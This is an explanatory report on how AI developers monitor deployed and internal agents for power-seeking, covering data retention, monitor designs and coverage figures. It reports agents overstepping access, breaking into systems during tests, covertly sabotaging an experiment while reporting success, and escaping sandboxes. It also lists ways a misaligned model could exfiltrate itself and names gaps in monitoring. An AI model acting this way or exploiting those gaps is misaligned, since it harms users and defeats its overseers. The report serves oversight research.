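# Monitoring deployed AI models for dangerous power-seeking: who would notice, and how much is watched

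## What counts as dangerous power-seeking, and what does it take to detect it?

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. When connected to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, it can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, sometimes for hours without supervision. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply agents to customers, use them in their own work, and monitor some of this activity. Automated systems, often language models themselves, read records of what an agent did and flag anything that looks dangerous. One danger is that an agent starts to acquire power that nobody gave it.

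### Power-seeking and loss of control

An AI system seeks power when it gains or keeps access, resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what anyone granted it. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists examples such as breaking out of a contained environment, obtaining money or computing capacity, making backup copies, misleading people about its goals, and resisting attempts to retrain it or shut it off. Carlsmith contrasts these with a faulty system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. The fault may do serious harm, but the system is not trying to extend its control over the grid or to stop engineers from taking it offline.

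Not all researchers define power-seeking by permission, as the definition above does. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test that puts models in charge of a simulated Linux server, counts an action as power-seeking when it goes beyond what the task requires. If an agent cannot finish its task without something it has no right to use, such as another team's budget, taking it is power-seeking only under the permission definition. Permission is more practical for monitoring because a reviewer can often look up what an agent was allowed to do, whereas what a task requires is a matter of judgement. Azarm and colleagues ran into this difficulty when the language models they used as judges flagged too many harmless extras, and the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions.

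Much power-seeking in this broad sense is trivial. An agent that opens a folder it wasn't allowed to read has exceeded its permissions, but this usually has no consequences. Power-seeking becomes dangerous when it is unauthorized, consequential and hard to reverse.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes an AI as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Power that people hand over voluntarily does not count, although he notes that it makes later rogue behaviour easier. For example, an agent that already does most of a company's security work is well placed to sabotage it. Carlsmith's 2021 argument concerns power-seeking that collectively causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, but a company monitoring its own agents has reason to care about far smaller losses.

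Power-seeking differs from ordinary malfunction most in how hard it can be to reverse. Carlsmith observes that a capable agent might try to avoid being corrected, whereas nuclear contamination, though difficult to clean up, does not resist cleanup. He also gives a milder case, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but still obeys when told to let go, so a single human instruction ends the misuse of force.

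The extreme outcome is loss of control, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define as AI systems operating outside effective human or automated control, where regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Their paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, notes that people can observe it fully only after it has happened, so monitoring has to look for earlier and smaller signs. The paper scores models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores, so a low score on any one holds down the total. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with failure rates in simulated scenarios. The correlation is partly due to how failure was defined, since the score includes the ability to evade monitoring and a run counted as a failure only if the agent had also evaded the monitor.

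### Why an agent might seek power

Carlsmith's argument applies to systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict how power would help those plans. Suppose such a system pursues an objective its designers did not intend. Money, computing capacity and access would help with almost any objective, because they give the system more options and make it more likely that one of them will work. Being switched off or retrained would make success less likely. The system therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even if nobody trained it to value either. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps.

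Carlsmith cites a small precedent in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in that world because doing so helped them win. The example shows the mechanism in a very simple setting, and Carlsmith does not claim much more for it.

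Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument is too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim, and he thinks language models' grasp of ethics counts against it. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer quickly, the model declined and gave sensible reasons.

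His logic is sound, but the evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model's answer to an ethical question is a poor guide to how it acts during a task. For example, Anthropic mentions in a September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its Claude models that Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing during a business evaluation, though it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

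Carlsmith has since moved some way towards the critics. In a later essay, he writes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, and that having some incentive to seek power is not enough to make an agent do so. The agent's choice also depends on how good it thinks its best legitimate option is, how much it expects to gain from power, how strongly it objects to the steps required, and how bad it thinks it would be to try and fail. Time matters too, because an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for extra computers that it could not take over and benefit from before the deadline. On this account, monitoring can deter an agent as well as catch it, since an attempt is worth less to an agent that expects to be caught. The remaining dispute is over how often training will produce agents with long-range goals and too few scruples to hold those goals in check,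 and neither philosopher has data that would settle it.

### The commoner case: overstepping to finish a task

Most of what researchers and developers have documented so far is more mundane. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent "overeager" if it completes a harmless task but takes steps the user never approved along the way. When asked to tidy up a folder, three of four widely used coding agents destroyed an old configuration file. The task still passes as complete, as *SNARE* (2026) notes, so the user may have no reason to look further.

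*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what leads agents to break rules by giving ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could either request an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern is more consistent with an agent trying to finish its task than with one pursuing its own goals, although the researchers do not infer a motive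 from the behavior. Azarm and colleagues, using a different test and definition, found rates of power-seeking between zero and about 5% for each of seven models.

Agents also seem to rely heavily on explicit statements of what they are authorised to do, which real users seldom write. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, cites an experiment in which the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included such a statement, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when it was removed.

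Overstepping ranges from minor to serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around a token or a fee to reach restricted data, and reports minimal real-world impact. In a more serious incident, from Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Mythos 5 was taking part in a security exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. It classed the behaviour as recklessness in pursuit of the task, combined with a biased reading of the evidence that the target was real.

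A monitor can observe an agent's actions and perhaps its written reasoning, but not its motive directly. An agent that borrows a password to finish a job can leave the same log entries as one that borrows it to gain power. A better clue is whether the access outlasts the task. One warning sign in *SysAdmin* is an agent adding its own key to the administrator's account while configuring remote login as instructed, which would let it get back in later.

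### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when a person directs a model to do harm. Misalignment is when the model itself acts against what its developer and user intend. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

In the misuse case, a fictional founder winding up a company had an agent running GPT-5.5 write to his investors. The agent had access to a file listing a $35,000 transfer to the founder's personal account. Its draft reply to a doubtful investor left out the transfer, and it later removed the line about the transfer from the file at the founder's request.

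In Lynch and colleagues' misalignment case, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a team that had approved an experiment the model objected to. It secretly substituted a file of zeros, which made the experiment do nothing, and reported a successful run. It admitted the change when the project lead questioned it directly. The model intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

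Different people are in a position to detect the two cases. The founder knows about the fraud but will not report it, so the developer or the victims have to discover it. The project lead is the victim of the sabotage, and she has both the motive and the access to check for it. A monitor that reads only customers' requests has some chance of noticing the fraud but almost none of noticing the sabotage, because no customer requested it.

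### Where models run and who holds the record

Any of this can be detected only if someone has a record of it, and who has that record depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the record | What the developer cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, such as a chatbot | The developer | What the user does elsewhere with the output |
| Developer's programming interface (API), on which other companies build products | The developer, for prompts and outputs, subject to its retention terms; the customer, for its own systems | What the agent's actions did inside the customer's systems |
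| Cloud reseller, which offers the model through its own service | The cloud company and the customer | Often the prompts and outputs as well |
| The developer's own offices | The developer | In principle, nothing |
| Third-party host running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download | The host, if it keeps logs, and the customer | Everything |
| Private machine | The machine's owner, if anyone | Everything |

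Evidence from a single session can be split between two places. Coding agents commonly run on a programmer's computer, with access to its files, command line and network, while the model that directs them runs on the AI developer's servers. The AI developer therefore has a record of the commands the agent proposed, but whether they worked, and any damage they did, may be visible only on the programmer's computer.

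### The steps of detection

Detecting power-seeking requires a record of what the agent did. *Overeager Coding Agents* counts a test run only if the researchers logged every channel through which the agent could overstep, because the verdict can't account for actions they didn't observe. Few real workplaces keep logs this complete.

Next, a monitor has to flag the right part of the record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of agents' sessions, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up only in August, when staff were assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%.

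A person then has to review the flag. No staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic had Claude sift them. Human attention is scarce at this step, and every false alarm uses some of it.

The reviewer must also recognise what the transcript shows. Anthropic's investigators reviewed the first three incidents in July and judged them closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, the company withdrew that interpretation and called the behaviour misaligned. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

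Finally, someone has to act in time. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the earliest of the incidents it found dated from April. The transcripts had gone unread for months. A live monitor shortens the delay by acting before a human reviews the transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one, introduced for test environments, that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human.

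METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them, but only if it is applied. The catalogue contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse ones that companies missed or did not disclose.

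A calculation with invented figures shows how losses at each step add up. Suppose that 1,000 cases of dangerous power-seeking occur:

- Systems record 80% of them, which leaves 800.
- Monitors flag 90% of the recorded cases, which leaves 720.
- People review half of the flags, which leaves 360.
- Reviewers recognise 80% of what they read for what it is, which leaves 288.

The chance of catching any one case is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.288, or about 29%, although only one of the four rates is below 80%. If someone acts on nine in ten recognised cases, the chance that a case is both caught and acted on is about 26%. A perfect monitor would raise the 29% only to 32%, while reviewing every flag instead of half would raise it to 58%.

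The example assumes that reviewers pick flags at random. If they start with the most alarming flags, a serious case has a better than 29% chance of being caught. An agent that hides its actions could reduce the chance of detection by lowering several of the rates at once. The figure also applies to a single case, and an agent that repeats the behaviour gives its overseers more chances to catch it. When a model runs on a private machine, the developer's first rate is zero, so the product is also zero, however good the developer's monitors are.

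## What can developers see of their customers' use?

A developer can search a customer's sessions for power-seeking only while a record of them exists. Whether one exists, and for how long, depends on the product, the contract and, since June 2026, how capable the model is.

### Consumer apps and business interfaces

Consumers have little say over retention. Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from its free and paid consumer plans by default, including those from its coding agent Claude Code, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. "Covered Models" is the company's name for its most capable models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, all Mythos or Fable models designated since June 2026. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems check the stored text for harmful content. OpenAI lets eligible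 business customers opt out of storage, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported in August 2026 that this option did not extend to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

Businesses often use the models through an API instead. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

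Eligible businesses can ask for zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI approves each customer individually, and the customer is then responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic makes similar agreements but may keep data to meet legal duties or combat misuse.

Under zero retention, both companies still run automated checks on each exchange as it happens, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even when it discards the text. But neither company can reread the exchanges later. Anthropic went back through old transcripts and discovered that Claude had carried out break-ins during tests. If a customer had run those sessions under zero retention, Anthropic would have had only the classifiers' results to review.

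Agents also leave evidence in several places, each with its own retention rules. OpenAI's interface for agents isn't eligible for zero retention, so it may store the data an agent needs to continue its work, and keep that data until the customer deletes it. But if an agent works in a temporary container on OpenAI's servers, its files disappear when the container expires. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's retention policy. An investigator might therefore have the agent's instructions but not the files it created or the data it sent elsewhere.

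By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the data the company stores from business customers under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

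OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store what its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which would also warn a customer who was misusing the model.

### Models sold through other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Anthropic may see much less of this use. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, explains the rules for Bedrock, AWS's service for models from several developers. A customer can forbid retention, accept the model's default requirements, or allow AWS to share data with the model's developer. With Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps the data and Anthropic does not receive it, so Anthropic has no transcript to search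 if an agent misbehaves there.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are available on Bedrock only to customers who allow data sharing, apart from accounts with an approved exemption. AWS says it shares their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in AWS. Both can be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Amazon's systems. When a safety classifier declines a Fable 5 request, the customer can send it to Opus 4.8 instead. The response then stays with AWS under the rules for Opus 4.8. Anthropic can therefore miss responses to requests that had already given it some reason for concern, though many of those requests are presumably harmless.

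On Google's cloud, customers must also turn on data retention to use the Covered Models, and the data stays with Google. On Microsoft's cloud, a customer with zero retention has to set up a separate subscription for these models.

The table gives the standard terms, before the newer arrangements that both companies introduced in the second half of 2026.

| Channel | What the provider keeps | Who or what can review it |
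|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
| ChatGPT consumer plans | Depends on the user's data settings; no zero-retention option | OpenAI, under its consumer terms |
| OpenAI's API, default | Abuse monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | No prompts or outputs, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Automated systems during the request; staff only for those images |
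| Anthropic's API, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's API, other models under zero retention | Classifier results; text only for legal duties or to combat misuse | Automated systems during the request |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Automated systems; approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
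| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Data that AWS keeps and Anthropic does not receive | AWS |
| Google and Microsoft clouds, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |

Outsiders cannot tell from these terms how much business traffic runs under zero retention, so they cannot work out what share of all use a developer could search.

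### Why checking each exchange separately is not enough

Anthropic justified its 30-day rule by pointing to attacks that can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each failed attempt looks like an ordinary refusal when viewed alone.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a subtler case to reporters from Axios and other outlets. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

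An example with invented figures shows how much combining the conversations can help. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, that every attacker asks about all three subjects, and that 1% of innocent users ask about each subject. A monitor that flags everyone who asks about remote access flags 100 attackers and 9,999 innocent users, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. If innocent users' interests in the three subjects are independent, only about one innocent user asks about all three (999,900 × 0.01³ ≈ 1). If the monitor flagged only people who ask about all three, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

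In practice the three interests are not independent, because security professionals ask about all of them. If there are 900 such professionals, the share of correct flags falls to about 10%. That is still ten times better than checking single conversations, but someone has to distinguish the attackers from the professionals. The customer's security team is often best placed to do this because it knows whom the company has hired to test its systems.

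Stolen credentials are a related problem. An intruder using an employee's account may make requests that would be normal for someone else, so a monitor needs a history of how that employee usually behaves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to agents that seek power for themselves. One of the better clues is whether an agent keeps its access after its task ends, which usually shows only in a later session. Agents commonly send the recent history of their task with each request, so checking one request can cover much of a session, but not the next session or any work the agent has delegated to other agents.

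According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September threat report described an agent that took part in attacks on roughly 50 organisations. The agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Thirty days of records would help with many such cases, but not with cases that unfold over months. If an agent creates a spare login in March and first uses it in May, the March transcript will be gone by then unless a monitor flagged it at the time.

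### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. But organisations with zero retention had to give it up wherever they used the new models, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic called the policy essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but expected it to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

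Customers had practical reasons to object. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers, change its contracts and audit the supplier. Many of the businesses Anthropic consulted also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A reviewer at an AI company lacks the training and clearance that these businesses' own staff have to read it.

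European buyers also had to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and under the rules for health and financial records. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* claims that storing proprietary data violates the regulation. The Next Web's description is more accurate, because the GDPR protects personal data rather than business secrets and allows a company to use an outside processor under contract. But the company must also justify what it keeps and for how long, which is harder if the provider stores everything employees type for a month than if it stores nothing.

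On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while, it said, preserving zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form, but the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.

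Automated systems scan the content in both versions. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Even then, OpenAI's staff cannot open the conversation, although the customer may choose to share it, for instance to appeal a decision.

In the version where OpenAI stores the data, it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests from two of its main interfaces for automated safety review, according to its current documentation. A later review could miss an agent's activity if it was neither flagged at the time nor included in the sample.

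The day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data themselves, according to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers.

Anthropic's system can store prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated monitors read a rolling window of this traffic. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec). The customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages,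 the cloud company runs the monitors and the data never leaves its systems.

Anthropic describes this as combining the privacy of zero retention with monitoring. Before the announcement, Popular AI objected that moving a mandatory copy to the customer's cloud is not the same as having no copy. That is correct by definition, and the system needs the copy to work. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's system, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He considers such designs feasible but thinks the hard part is verifying them.

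By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun releasing their systems. OpenAI started its rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now covers both versions. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Its system works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come.

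The 30-day rule remains the default for Covered Models, but while Anthropic phases in the new system, it lets eligible organisations use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Some of the most capable agents available may therefore be running without the stored record that Anthropic called essential in August. Anthropic's live classifiers still check this traffic, and the company can withdraw the exception.

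### Who receives the flag

Both new designs give the customer a larger part in the investigation, which helps in some cases and hurts in others. If an agent acts against its user's wishes, the customer's security team has strong reason to investigate and can compare the transcript with its own server logs.

Misuse by the customer is harder to handle. In the case that Lynch and colleagues simulated, a flag sent only to the company could have gone to the founder who was committing the fraud. Large banks have security departments independent of the staff they monitor, but a small firm may not. OpenAI's design offers some protection because OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can act on the account without the customer's help.

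The developer may also learn less about its own model. Suppose the same agent gains unauthorised access once at each of 20 companies. Each security team might treat its case as an isolated fault and fix the permissions. A developer with all 20 transcripts could see that the model has a tendency that needs correcting. If the developer had only the category and severity of each alert, it could count the alerts but not compare what the agent did in each case, unless the customers agreed to share more.

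The location of the monitoring data also matters because an agent that administers a company's cloud systems may have wide access to the account where that data is stored. The customer has to make sure the agent's permissions don't cover the data. With Anthropic's system, customers set the access rules and audit logging themselves, so how well the data is separated from the agent will vary between companies.

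### What the monitors look for

Most of the signals Anthropic has named for its new system are signs of misuse: attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and stolen or leaked credentials. OpenAI's list includes people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Cyberattacks are a natural priority. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

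Both companies also say that they want to catch agents acting on their own. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after someone tells it to stop, which is a clear case of resisting correction. Anthropic refers to "autonomous misbehavior" as well as misuse, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's monitors can help identify agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Neither company has published how many such agents its monitoring of customers' traffic catches or misses.

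The two purposes overlap a good deal. A monitor can detect the use of stolen credentials whether a person or the agent decided to steal them. The overlap ends when an agent misuses access that it legitimately has. The agent that sabotaged an experiment in Lynch and colleagues' other simulation needed no stolen password or software exploit, so a monitor for cyberattacks would have had little to detect. Detecting the sabotage would mean comparing what the project team asked for with what the agent did and what it reported.

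Enforcement rules also focus on misuse by customers. OpenAI keeps abuse logs mainly to enforce its usage policies, which govern how customers may use its models. An agent that disobeys a customer may do a lot of damage without the customer breaking any rule. A classifier that looks for policy violations might still catch the agent's behaviour, but only if that behaviour resembles something the policies prohibit.

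Developers can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across a user's apps. Users can set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Checking actions is closer to monitoring for overstepping than searching for attackers is, and it can prevent harm even if nobody at OpenAI reads the transcript.

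### Studying use without reading every conversation

Developers also study customers' use in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, uses a Claude model to summarise individual conversations and then groups similar ones. Analysts see descriptions of the groups rather than the conversations, and the tool leaves out small groups to protect privacy. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though the individual conversations did not look harmful.

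Clio is well suited to finding behavior that many accounts share and nobody thought to look for, but poorly suited to finding a single agent that does something alarming once, because the minimum group size that protects users' privacy also hides rare events. A tool like this might reveal thousands of agents making spare logins for themselves, but it would probably miss the first few.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had searched conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic for deception by its models, such as claiming to have done something they had not. Its monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. This kind of deception isn't power-seeking, but the search shows that a developer can check real use for misconduct by the model as well as by the user.

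OpenAI has also turned de-identified conversations into tests. It removes the model's last reply, has a new model write a replacement, and checks the result for misaligned behaviour. A real conversation gives the new model fewer signs that it is being tested than an artificial scenario would. The method also lets OpenAI find problems before it releases the model. But the replacement reply only shows what the model would do next in that conversation, not what an agent would go on to do over several hours with access to a real company's accounts.

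### What the companies' threat reports show

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this work as one of several layers, along with writing policies, influencing training, testing models and enforcing rules in real time. It can uncover misuse whose evidence is spread over several agents and sessions, as in the campaign against roughly 50 organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Security* news page listed a report on a coordinated campaign of "model distillation", in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities.

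These cases are good evidence that developers can detect organised activity across many requests when they have the records, but weaker evidence that they can detect misaligned agents. People running a campaign tend to repeat themselves across accounts and targets, which gives a monitor many chances to notice, while an agent that oversteps during one company's task may do so only once. The reports also describe only what the companies caught. Without an estimate of how many campaigns they missed, readers can't tell whether fifty targets in one report means that monitoring works well or that attacks are common.

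## How closely do developers watch the agents they run themselves?

AI companies use their own agents heavily to write code, generate training data and run experiments. No customer contract limits which records of this work a developer may keep, so it can monitor these agents more closely than those its customers run. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how closely they monitor their own agents. Both rely mainly on offline monitoring, in which a language model reads transcripts after the agent has acted.

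### Why internal use is easier to watch and may matter more

When a customer runs an agent, the developer often sees a proposed command but not its effect. When the developer runs the agent itself, it can compare the transcript with its own server logs and read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before answering or acting. The employee who set the task can usually say what the agent was allowed to do.

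Employees also notice surprising behaviour without any monitor. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) noted that they routinely reported it, especially in the first days of using a new model. Employees usually had to approve any Claude Code command that was not on their list of allowed ones, but Anthropic considered this check weak, probably because almost everything they approve is harmless. Most let the tool change code without approval. They also have a lot of code to check. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

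Internal agents may also be able to do more lasting damage. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents can reach some company systems, read the documentation and code behind safeguards and, in some cases, try to change them. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) listed six ways in which a misaligned model could exploit such a position:

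- doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- hiding weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use;
- corrupting the training data of later models;
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
- running on the company's own computers outside its control, which Anthropic calls a "rogue internal deployment".

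A customer's agent rarely has the access to do any of these things. Several of them would also harm people who never used the original model, because a fault introduced while training its successor could reach every customer of the new model.

Developers also usually use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before any customer had it. In August the company disclosed a more powerful internal system, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Internal use is the only real use of such a model that anyone can monitor.

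This argument is mainly about misalignment. Releasing a model gives far more people the chance to misuse it, and monitoring employees' agents does little to address that.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor it had been running on its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor, built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads the whole session, including the messages, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity, and it sends suspicious cases to people for review.

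Over the five months, the system read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as a sustained attempt to pursue hidden goals ("coherent scheming").

In most of the cases the monitor found, agents were trying to get around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task. Some tried to disguise what they were doing. One agent that was denied access tried several times to evade the block before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions, which had encouraged it. Rewording them made similar cases less frequent but did not eliminate them. The company also found agents trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

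OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage, mostly from custom-built setups or agents running locally. If there were 20 million sessions in total, 0.1% would be 20,000. An engineer who builds an unusual setup may also give the agent unusual permissions, so the unmonitored sessions could be riskier on average than the monitored ones.

The 99.9% figure also covers only standard internal coding, so it does not measure how closely OpenAI watched its models during training or tests. OpenAI's models later escaped a sealed environment during a test by using an unknown software flaw, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July.

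Even with high coverage, the monitor can still miss misbehaviour in the traffic it processes. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often this happens in real traffic. The best evidence it offered was that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported.

### Anthropic's sampling

Anthropic monitors a smaller share of its agents' work but has published more about how it chooses that share. In February, its monitor covered Claude Code, the tool through which employees most often let Claude act directly. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands. Most of the others had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that the monitor could not yet protect adequately.

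Each check included the session's earlier actions as well as the latest one, so the monitor covered more than 10% of what agents did. The monitor raised around 10,000 flags a week. Software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

By April, Anthropic had two monitors. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. It covered most employees, and for the most common agent programs it read every output in which the model had used extended reasoning. The other monitor also read the instructions and tool results that the agent had received, which gave it more context to judge an action by. It read much less:

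| Internal traffic | Share read by the monitor that sees full context |
|---|---|
| Exchanges in which an agent takes an action, from the most common agent programs | 25% |
| Other API traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | 0.02% |
| Anything flagged by the other monitor | 100% |

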